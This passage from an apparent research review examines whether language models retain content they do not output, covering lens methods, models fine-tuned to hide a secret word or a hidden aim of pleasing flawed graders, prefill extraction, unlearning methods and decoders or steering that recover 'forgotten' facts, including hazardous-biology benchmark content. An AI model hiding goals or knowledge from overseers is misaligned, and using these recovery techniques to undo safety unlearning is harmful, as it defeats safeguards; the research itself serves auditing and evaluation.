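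Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model does seem to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer, because swapping the concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the lens vector for "spider" already contains a little of "8".

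Only a small part of a concept's representation seems to affect whether the model can say it. The researchers derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging hidden states for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They then split each vector into a part composed of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part carried only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. They then used each part, scaled to the same size, to swap in another item. The lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. A probe can use the remainder, so it can decode a concept very accurately from a part of the state that has hardly any effect on what the model would say.

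Another experiment comes closer to suppression. The researchers gave the model 63 texts that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" in the late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the early middle layers hardly affected naming the described country, but the model gave that country about five times as often when asked for a different one.

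So in the early middle layers, the model needs to represent the word in order to avoid it. This agrees with the earlier argument about unlikelihood loss, although here the avoidance came from a prompt instruction, and training might produce it differently.

### Models trained to keep a word secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. For each of the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Further examples trained the model to withhold the word when asked for it directly.

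The models did learn their secret words. When researchers asked them for hints about a word of their choice, they chose the secret word about as consistently as a Gemma model that hadn't been fine-tuned but had the word in its prompt. The secret word was never a target during fine-tuning but often was during pretraining, so this is again a case of a model learning a new use for a word it could already write.

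Cywiński and colleagues tested whether a lens exposes the secret by giving an auditor, the smaller model Gemma 3 4B, one guess at it. The auditor saw one prompt and one response, with or without a list of the lens's top tokens from a middle layer of the secret-keeping model. The test had two versions and used 100 prompts with 10 responses each. They ran the same tests on models trained to use the user's gender without revealing it, and on Llama 3.3 70B, trained to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it.

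On ordinary prompts, where the response itself may contain a hint, the logit lens significantly raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor tokens read from the original model's hidden states on the same text. These tokens did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from what fine-tuning had added, not from the text alone.

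On prompts that demanded the secret directly, no method worked well for the secret-word models. The researchers attribute this to the model being able to refuse without representing the word, so that the word is present in the hidden states for only a fraction of the responses. If that is right, a lens that finds no trace of the word during a refusal is accurate about that position but isn't evidence that the model lacks the word, since the same model represents it when it has to give a hint.

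The most successful method, which did not use hidden states, was to begin the model's response with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. This or a similar method revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but worked less well for the secret words. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning having strongly suppressed the particular English token. Success improved notably when they also asked for the word in another language. The models could apparently produce a word for the concept, as long as it wasn't the one that training had discouraged. This suggests a block near the output rather than a missing representation, at least in this kind of model.

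Narrow fine-tuning can make lens results misleading. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on the relevant conversations. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general, and made the methods based on hidden states look unrealistically effective for the secret words. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a small set of masked texts and then finds the masked content with a lens should check for the same artefact.

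### What an empty lens can hide

"Gold", "moon" and "flag" were easy targets in one respect, because pretraining had given each of them a good readout row. Even with a good row, one lens can miss content that another finds. *Verbalizable Representations* tested a model trained to please the flawed models that graded its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, the Jacobian lens often had "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

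The Jacobian lens also misses content that the model is demonstrably using, such as line length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared near the top of the lens's list. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties in the lens changed this answer to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. Verb tense gave a similar result. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, even with the lens part of the probe removed, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

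In these cases, the model uses information automatically and doesn't need a word to do so. The same may be true of much of what a model learns from masked text, such as whether a comment is toxic. *Capacity without Access* describes a similar pattern in the geometry of language models more generally. Their middle layers keep a wide variety of features, but these project only weakly onto the directions that matter for the output, and a lens detects them mainly through those directions.

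The Jacobian lens has two further limits of its own. In the first third of the layers, its top tokens are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is a bad approximation that far from the output. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and it recovers unspoken concepts much less often when their names are several tokens long. Most personal names are that long, so a search for Roshni Rahman's name would have to look for the first fragment of "Roshni".

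### Rows that training never shaped

A more basic problem arises when the model has never had the token as a training target. Leaving aside the normalisation and the tuned lens's offset, all three lenses give a token $c$ the score

$$(M_\ell h_\ell)\cdot w_c = h_\ell \cdot (M_\ell^{\top} w_c)$$

where $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $A_\ell$ or $J_\ell$. Whatever a lens shows about $c$ therefore depends on its readout row $w_c$. If two tokens have the same row, they get the same score at every layer and position, whatever the hidden states contain.

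Suppose we overwrote the readout row for "spider" with random numbers in a normal model with separate input and output matrices. For any given text, every hidden state would stay the same, because the readout comes after all of them. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model would still work out that the animal is a spider and answer 8. But the lens vector for "spider" would now point in a random direction, so the word should disappear from the lens. Its absence would result from the changed row, so we couldn't use it to infer that the representation was missing.

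Masking a token from the start of training would do something close to this. As the gradient formulas showed, training would never pull the token's row towards contexts where the token fits, and would only push the row away from states where the model wrongly predicts the token. The rows of two tokens masked this way would be pushed away from much the same states, so they would differ mainly in their random starting values, and a lens would rank the two tokens more or less by chance. In a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, the row is also trained when the token appears in the input, so the lens might do better.

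The argument is weaker for masks applied late in training, or for names made of ordinary word pieces, because the unembedding rows for those tokens have been training targets many times. Applying a Jacobian lens at the end of a question about Rahman would therefore be a reasonable test of Wang and colleagues' model. If the first piece of her name ranked far above the first pieces of other authors' names, the model would be representing her name at the position where it could have written it. A low rank would be harder to interpret.

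A lens may also show that a model has understood a masked word by listing related words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read "shark" and a comma, the Jacobian lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If training had masked "shark" throughout, the unembedding rows for these other words would still be usable. This method should work for a word with many closely related words, but it would be less useful for telling one invented author from another.

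Another option is to avoid the readout row and compare hidden states with the vectors that represent tokens at the input, which do get trained when the model reads those tokens. Cywiński and colleagues also tried this, but for the user's gender it sometimes brought up words for both genders. It is also unclear how well input vectors describe states in the middle of a model.

The Anthropic researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words, mainly to handle multi-token words. They had a model write short passages that lead up to each word without using it. They then averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages and contrasted each average with the average for other words. Since this method doesn't use the readout, it could in principle be applied to a masked word too. But someone has to know where the word belongs, so the template lens is a set of probes, with the same problems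 as other probes. Like the tuned lens, it also tends to jump ahead to the final answer.

### Borrowing another checkpoint's readout

He and colleagues tried a different way round the problem, which keeps the hidden state and exchanges the readout. As mentioned earlier, they divide a change in a token's logit into parts due to the hidden state, the readout row and the two together. If primes mark the later of two checkpoints, the split for a token $v$ is

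$$\ell_v' - \ell_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v \;+\; h\cdot(w_v' - w_v) \;+\; (h' - h)\cdot(w_v' - w_v)$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example with $a = 0.5$, "She" had a logit 0.5 higher than "Roshni". If one step of unlikelihood training, with a step size of 0.5, changes both the rows and the hidden state, the difference grows to 1.30. About three quarters of the increase comes from the rows and nearly all the rest from the hidden state, but this split can't be worked out from the logits alone.

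A readout swap isolates the second term. It takes the last hidden state from checkpoint $t$ and decodes it with the readout from checkpoint $s$:

$$\ell^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)}\big(W_U^{(s)}\big)^{\top}$$

If the borrowed readout gives the right answer where the model's own does not, the hidden state contained information that the model's readout did not express.

The main test was whether Pythia models choose a verb that agrees with its subject. He et al. compared a probe, the model's own readout, and the best readout from other intermediate checkpoints.

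| Model and prompt | Point in training | Probe | Own readout | Best other readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | Step 512 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | Step 512 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The author that admires the senators" | End | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

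The first row shows the gap described in the first section, measured with a slightly weaker probe. Step 512 is only 0.4% of the way through training. The gap is a clear instance of misalignment because the probe read the last hidden state at the position just before the verb.

But the borrowed readouts also failed. A row that will later distinguish "is" from "are" doesn't help if the early hidden state encodes number in a direction the row never aligns with. A successful swap therefore shows that the readout was at fault, but a failed swap doesn't show that the content is missing, and in this case it was present.

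The last row of the table shows that the gap can remain after training, but that row's probe already scored 0.73 before training began, so some of the information came from the words themselves. The Pythia-1B probe for the same kind of sentence started near chance, at 0.56, and at the end of training it still scored about 0.2 higher than the model's own choice.

### Where borrowed readouts help

Swapping readouts worked better for predicting ordinary text. He et al. took hidden states from training step 256 of Pythia-1B and decoded them with the readout from step 1,000. This lowered the next-token loss by an average of 1.50 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) on Wikipedia text in nine languages.

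With the best readout for each language, the gain was 2.54 nats for Thai, 2.04 for Hindi and 1.03 for Russian, but only 0.05 for English. Pythia's training text is overwhelmingly English, so tokens for writing Thai had seldom been targets by step 256. This pattern would be expected if readout rows lag furthest behind for the tokens that have least often been targets, and it is the closest these results come to testing the argument about untrained rows.

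He and colleagues point out that this test cannot separate the effect of training share from those of script and tokenisation. The gain could also come from fairly crude information. Even a hidden state that encodes little more than "this text is in Thai" would lower the loss a good deal, once the readout can turn that into higher scores for Thai characters.

There is also a geometric difficulty with comparing checkpoints. If we rotate all the last hidden states by a matrix $R$ and rotate the readout rows in the same way, no logit changes:

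$$(hR)(W_U R)^{\top} = h R R^{\top} W_U^{\top} = h W_U^{\top}$$

The orientation of the whole system is therefore arbitrary and could drift during training. A borrowed readout might do badly because its orientation differs from that of the model's own readout, or do well because of how the two happen to line up, so He and colleagues also tested borrowed readouts after rotating them to match the model's own, a procedure called Procrustes alignment. For early hidden states, the same checkpoint's readout still predicted text best. But the gain in verb agreement on Pythia-1B became a loss, as described in the first section.

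The alignment is itself open to question because it fits one rotation to the entire vocabulary, while verb agreement may depend on very few directions. He et al. found eight directions in the readout that seem to carry most of the information about agreement. Removing these from the hidden states of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 took away at most 1% of their length, but lowered the model's own accuracy from 0.78 to 0.50. A rotation that fits the vocabulary well could easily distort such a small component. So the drop after alignment doesn't prove that the original gain was an accident, but a gain that depends on the choice of alignment is weak evidence that the early state already contained the answer.

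Swapping in old unembedding rows could be quite informative for a model whose names were masked late in training. The checkpoint from just before the masking still has the old rows for those names, and a short period of further training probably doesn't rotate the model's representations very far. Researchers could decode the masked model's hidden states with the old rows and see whether the right name moves up the ranking. A token masked from the start has no earlier checkpoint to draw on, so its row would have to come from a twin model trained without the mask, and aligning the two models' representations would matter much more.

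### Changing how fast the readout learns

A swap compares saved checkpoints once training is over. He and colleagues also intervened during training. They trained three small models, each with 31 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order and from the same starting weights, changing only the learning rate of the readout. It was a quarter of the normal rate in one model, normal in the second and four times normal in the third.

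To measure the gap between what the hidden states contain and what the model expresses, the researchers grouped tokens into four classes by frequency and tested predictions of the next token's class. Early in training, a probe on the hidden states predicted the class better than the model's own output did, and its lead was larger when the readout was slower. The gap had closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast models, and by step 2,048 in the slow one.

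Readout swaps gave the same ordering. In the slow model, the readout from step 512 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fast model, no swapped-in readout did better than the model's own. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fast model's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but at the end of training all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

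This is better evidence than the swaps alone that a slow readout can keep a model from outputting what it already represents, but it is still limited. He and colleagues trained each model only once, and the readout made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The frequency of the next token is also a much coarser property than a name or a fact. A faster readout also sends different gradients to the layers below, so the hidden states of the three models differed too.

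The comparison with the slow model only partly applies to a masked token. A slow readout gets the same kind of training signal as a fast one and eventually catches up. If a token is masked from the start, its readout row lacks part of that signal, so there is no reason to expect it to catch up with more training of the same kind.

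## Models trained to suppress what they had already learned

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove a model's ability to produce content it has already learned, without training a new model on filtered data. Before unlearning begins, training has already adjusted the readout rows to make the content's tokens more likely, and the layers below compute the content at the positions where the model has to write it. A token masked from the start of training, by contrast, never gets a readout row that fits it.

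Training can stop a model from producing content by breaking the path to the output at any one point, and the smallest change that works may leave most of the path intact. We therefore expect unlearned content to be outranked or misaligned, whereas masked names should mostly not be computed at the writing position. Rathi and Radford found that a model treated with RMU relearned medicine faster than a filtered one, which fits this expectation but is indirect evidence. Several groups have looked for the leftover content inside unlearned models.

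### Two families of unlearning

Unlearning methods divide the data into a forget set, which the model should no longer reproduce, and a retain set, on which it should behave as before. Most methods lower the probability of the answers in the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by minimising $\log p$ of each answer token instead of $-\log p$. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is $1 - p$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01 the gradient is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for unlikelihood loss. The loss has no minimum at which training would settle, because $\log p$ has no lower limit.

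Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the probability $p$ of the whole answer with the probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ that a frozen reference model gives it:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives the ordinary gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by $2p^\beta/(p^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 when both models assign the answer the same probability, and 0.18 when the trained model assigns it a tenth of the reference model's probability.

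Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For unlearning, $y^-$ is the true answer and $y^+$ is a refusal such as "I'm not sure." The model can reduce this loss just by making the refusal more likely, which would rank the refusal above the true answer.

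RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) belongs to the second family. Its training targets hidden states at chosen layers rather than output probabilities, moving the states away from their old values on the forget set while keeping them the same on the retain set. Acting on the states directly does not necessarily remove more of the content, because a state can move a long way and still carry the same information in a different form.

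### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how such training suppresses toxic content in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. An MLP layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, to the hidden state, where the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. Some of these vectors point in the direction of a toxicity probe and raise the logits of swear words.

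DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors, which had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. Their weights $m_i$ fell because small changes in many earlier vectors added up to an offset that moved the hidden state out of the region where the toxic vectors become active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors rather than removing them. In all three examples they print, the swear word was no longer the most likely next token but was still among the top five.

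Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later found that the toxic vectors explain only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They set the weights of the 256 most toxic vectors in the original model to their values after DPO. This produced 24% of that reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts that reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. Because this experiment leaves out the nearly half of neurons that DPO shifted the other way, it is better evidence of what is sufficient for the effect than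 of how DPO produces it.

The revision changes the mechanism but not the conclusion that the weights for writing toxic text survive. It also places the suppression before the readout, because DPO changes the hidden state that reaches the readout but barely changes the readout itself. Neither study tested whether the model still recognised toxic text after DPO, so we can't compare these models directly with Wang and colleagues' masked ones.

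### Directions that the readout ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that silent outputs and informative hidden states can easily go together. Moving a hidden state along a unit vector $v$ changes the logits by $W_U v$. If every logit changes by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay the same. They call $v$ an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction if

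$$\min_\lambda \max_i \big|(W_U v)_i - \lambda\big| \le \varepsilon$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, moving along the second coordinate changes the logits of "She", "Roshni" and "Evelyn" by $0$, $a$ and $-a$, so $\varepsilon$ is $a$.

Their theorem uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $\mu_S$ the average position of the hidden state along $v$ for a given $S$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise around that average. Then

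$$I(S; h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad\qquad I(S; \text{output} \mid \text{context}) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $N$, the entropy power, measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads. The first bound depends only on the layers below the readout and the second mainly on the readout, so a model could keep a great deal of information in its hidden states and reveal almost none of it.

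The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that unlearning causes it. It also fits real models poorly. The proof assumes noise that is independent of the prompt, but in a language model the prompt completely determines the hidden state, so there is no such noise. And if $S$ has only finitely many possible values, such as a list of names, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the first bound guarantees nothing. Still, the two-dimensional example with $a = 0$ establishes the basic point without the theorem.

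### What a trained decoder recovers

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new readout for each layer to find out whether real unlearned models are like this. Each readout starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own, then trains on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set. They test it on the other 20%, where it has to write whole answers from that layer's hidden states, unlike a probe that only outputs yes or no.

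They used three benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors, including Evelyn Desmet. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 20 of them, and a second model judged whether its answers implied the true ones.
- MUSE-News tests whether Llama-2-7B can continue news articles word for word and answer questions about the news. Scores measure the overlap with the true text.
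- WMDP-Bio covers hazardous biology. The researchers turned its multiple-choice questions into open ones for Zephyr-7B, and another language model graded the answers.

On TOFU, the decoders recovered more than the models wrote for almost every method. On MUSE-News, they recovered a good deal of verbatim text at several layers, and decoders at the last few layers also answered questions better than the models did. When asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO wrote 2004, while a decoder at layer 28 correctly wrote 2005.

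On WMDP, RMU had looked more effective than NPO, with a lower multiple-choice accuracy (31.2% against 42.5%), and earlier linear probes had also found little. But the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the models trained to lower output probabilities. Disturbing the hidden states had apparently made the content harder to classify without making it much harder to write out.

The models' outputs revealed more of what they had been trained to suppress than the phrase "illusion of forgetting" suggests. The following scores measure what the models wrote using their own readouts. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, a method that trains the model so that such decoders fail.

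| Model | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, within 64 samples | News, verbatim | News, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 22.4 | 80.5 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant | 15.6 | 76.4 | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | not tested | not tested |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 0.9 | 40.1 |

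On TOFU, the model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly even before unlearning, and it kept about half of that score or more under every method. Most of the answers still turned up within 64 samples. The model's own readout can produce these answers but ranks others above them, so no new decoder is needed to explain them. The verbatim news text is a cleaner test of hidden content, at least for NPO, because the model's own output of that text had fallen almost to zero.

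### Could the decoder supply the answer?

Reisizadeh and colleagues score their new readout on held-out questions because, for Llama-2-7B, it has about 131 million weights and only 80 news questions to train on. Held-out questions are not a sufficient test if their answers overlap with the training answers. Each TOFU author has 20 questions, so a random split puts about 16 of them in the training set. A readout that learned to produce "French literature" for one question about an author could repeat it for another question about the same author. It would need only the author's identity from the hidden state, and the question already contains that. The paper does not describe keeping all of an author's questions on the same side of the split.

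Some of the score could also come from guessing. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) gave TOFU questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B before either model had trained on TOFU. The models' answers already contained 44% and 37% of the true answers, measured by word overlap, probably because TOFU answers repeat much of the question. The stricter test of meaning that Reisizadeh and colleagues used for TOFU should remove most of this effect, but their news scores measure overlap.

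The most important control is to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such baseline in their main results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how much this control can matter in a simpler setting, where classifiers had to forget one whole class. A linear probe recovered the class with 98.2% accuracy from the original model, 70% to 83% from four unlearned models whose own outputs almost never named it, and 45.1% from a model retrained without it. The features the retrained model had learned for other classes were evidently enough for a probe trained with labels to pick out many of the examples. The gap between the unlearned and retrained models is therefore the fair measure of what unlearning left behind, and it is still large here.

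For the language models, it would also be useful to split the data by author or article and to repeat the training with the answers shuffled between questions. PARS already provides a partial control. A decoder that could supply the content from any hidden state would also succeed on the PARS model, but when given the stag-party question, the decoder wrote something about Silicon Valley. After brief further training on some of the forget set, the PARS model also recovered less verbatim text than the others, scoring 26.8 compared with 41.5 for NPO. So removing what a decoder can read seems to remove something the model itself could use. However, PARS trains specifically against such decoders, so its hidden states may be unusually hard to read in general.

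If the results hold up under these controls, they would be better evidence about generation than most probe results. The decoder starts from the model's state at the end of the question, where the model would begin its answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe used a state from after the model had processed a proposed answer. The decoder's later tokens are weaker evidence, because the model also processes the part of the answer already written and may complete the rest from it.

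### Suppression across languages

Intervening with something that can't contain the answers avoids the problem of the trained decoder. Xiang and colleagues did this in a study of unlearning in several languages. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained models on all 200 authors in one or more of the five languages, and then used DPO with refusals to make them forget two authors. They repeated the unlearning with five different pairs of authors.

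Even before unlearning, their models show a gap between retrieving a fact and writing it. Qwen2.5-7B, trained in English on facts about the authors, did badly when answering German questions in German. Telling it to answer in English raised its score by 61 points. It could process the German questions and retrieve the facts, but mostly couldn't express them in German.

Unlearning also spread between languages. A model trained in Turkish scored 99 on the Turkish questions but only 11 on the English ones, yet unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the two languages share an internal representation of the facts, so that suppressing one affects the other. Part of the reason may simply be that names look much the same in English and Turkish, so a model that has learned to refuse whenever it reads a certain name would refuse in both.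 Unlearning in Russian or Chinese, which use other scripts, lowered the Turkish score by only 16 or 17 points.

To locate the change, Xiang and colleagues compared each question's hidden state at the last prompt token before and after unlearning. The cosine between the two stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped, though somewhat earlier for Chinese questions. This suggests that unlearning mainly affects how the model turns a fact into words. But even unrelated questions have a high cosine in these models, and a fact could depend on a component too small to affect the cosine. Xiang and colleagues also warn that similarity doesn't measure whether a model retrieves a fact.

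They also found that the unlearned model's states did not return to where they were before it learned about any of the authors, and they take this as a further sign of suppression. That inference is weak because the unlearned model is still supposed to know the other 198 authors, so even perfect unlearning should not return it to its original state. The right comparison would be a model trained only on those 198.

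The steering result is stronger. Xiang and colleagues made a second model forget a different set of authors and measured the average change in its hidden states on English questions. They then applied the reverse of this change to the first model while it answered questions about the authors it had forgotten. The steering vectors were therefore the same for every question and were not derived from the forgotten authors or their answers.

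This restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma-2-9B. Although the vectors came from English questions, they also restored some of the answers in all four other languages. In Qwen the effect outside English was largest for Chinese, and in Gemma recovery was nearly complete across languages. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. The researchers also repeated the test with vectors from Chinese questions and with other unlearning methods, and report these best recovery scores, in per cent:

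| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, vectors from Chinese | 68 | 50 | 42 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, gradient ascent | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NPO | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

These figures are upper bounds. To estimate the worst possible leakage, Xiang and colleagues chose settings such as steering strength by how well they worked on the forget set itself. They did not tune the random vectors separately, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. But choosing a few settings can't put dozens of specific answers into a model, so the answers must have come from the model's own weights, through computations that still worked once the steering had offset the change made by unlearning.

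After DPO, the vector may mostly remove a tendency to refuse, letting the model give the answer ranked just below the refusal. Gradient ascent and NPO don't train refusals, so recovery after those methods suggests that the result is more general. Either way, the readout rows must still have been usable, since the steering left them unchanged. For a name masked from the start, steering would have no earlier ability to restore and no suppressing shift to reverse.

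The study covers only two models and simple facts they learned in a short fine-tuning run. Suppression training could have a different effect on facts from pretraining, which may have appeared in many different contexts.

### A suppressed feature in a small network

In a language model, we can't see exactly how one fact contributes to a hidden state. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to show this. It compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers, then tries to reconstruct all 16. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the hidden space. They first trained the network normally, then froze the encoder, which produces the hidden state, and added a penalty on the output for B.

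Each output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When only B is present, with magnitude $m$, its output is

$$\hat{x}_B = \max(0,\; q m + b)$$

Suppose $q = 0.5$ and suppression has lowered the bias $b$ from $-0.1$ to $-0.6$. Even at its largest magnitude, $m = 1$, B now gives $-0.1$ before the ReLU and zero after it. The score still rises with B, but the output stays at zero. Restoring the old bias raises the output to 0.4.

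In 100 trained networks, suppression reduced the AUC for detecting B to 0.505, about chance. Restoring that one bias raised it to 0.815. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false positives, the network then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Interference from other features was one reason the recovery was incomplete. No readout could fully recover B, because A and B cancel in the hidden state. For example, an input with 0.3 of A produces the same hidden state as one with 0.6 of A and 0.3 of B.

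An increase in the output does not by itself show recovery. The researchers also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the suppressed score. With the numbers above, B alone then gives an output of 0.1, but A alone, which contributes $-0.5$, gives 1.1. This change produced a larger response to A than to B in all 100 networks. In language models, too, a claim of recovery needs a test on inputs where the content would be wrong.

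Samanta and colleagues also report several cases in which restoring the bias fails or isn't needed:

| Network | AUC before suppression | After suppression | With the old bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer after a fixed encoder | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Extra trainable layer before the readout | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Smooth activation (GELU) instead of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Trainable encoder | 0.853 | near chance | 0.501 |

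With an extra layer, restoring B's whole readout row and its bias raised the AUC only to 0.688, because the state reaching the readout had changed. With the smooth activation, suppression made the output about twenty times smaller but barely changed the order of the scores, so B was never really hidden. With a trainable encoder, B's contribution to the hidden state shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and a linear probe did little better than chance. A more flexible probe still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so the information was faint but still present. That probe fell to chance only when the researchers added a little noise.

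The penalty on B was not the main cause of this shrinkage. When the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution shrank just as much. When they trained only B's own output, it hardly shrank. The reason is that B occurs independently of the other features, so in their reconstructions it acts as noise. If $v$ is B's contribution to the hidden state and $\sigma_B^2$ its variance, then under simplifying assumptions the error on the other outputs is

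$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs react to each direction. Training can reduce this error by shrinking the parts of $v$ that the other outputs pick up.

The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works in the same way, and its one test on a small transformer provides little evidence that it does. Raising the bias of a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but raising a token's bias always increases its probability, whatever the hidden state contains. The more useful lesson is that training on retained data, during or after suppression, could gradually erase the suppressed content if that content doesn't help with anything else. In language, this condition is rarely met. If a name helps a model predict the facts that follow it, the model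 should keep representing the name at the position where it reads it, even if nothing rewards the model for writing it.

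## Fine-tuning studies: telling reconnection from new learning

A model that never writes a certain name may write it correctly after fine-tuning. The training may have reconnected an existing representation of the name to the output, or it may have taught the model the name from scratch, and the new outputs look the same either way. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for fine-tuning than for steering, because fine-tuning can add almost any content given enough data and parameters.

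Researchers who study unlearning often measure how much training it takes to bring back lost content, for example by counting training steps. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this measure lacks a baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps, that suggests hidden knowledge only if a model without the fact would need many more. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow later fine-tuning, so relearning can take longer even though nothing was removed. Researchers can get around this by testing on facts that the fine-tuning data could not have taught, comparing with a model that never had the content, or restricting which parameters training can change.

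### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the weights it leaves behind would be no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer, this means

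$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Researchers can't compute this for a large model, so they approximate it. They take a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. Then they fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Since $T$ can't teach $V$, any accuracy on $V$ above chance must come from information that survived in the weights. Training on $T$ can bring $V$ back because the same unlearning suppressed both, so undoing it for some facts may undo it for the rest.

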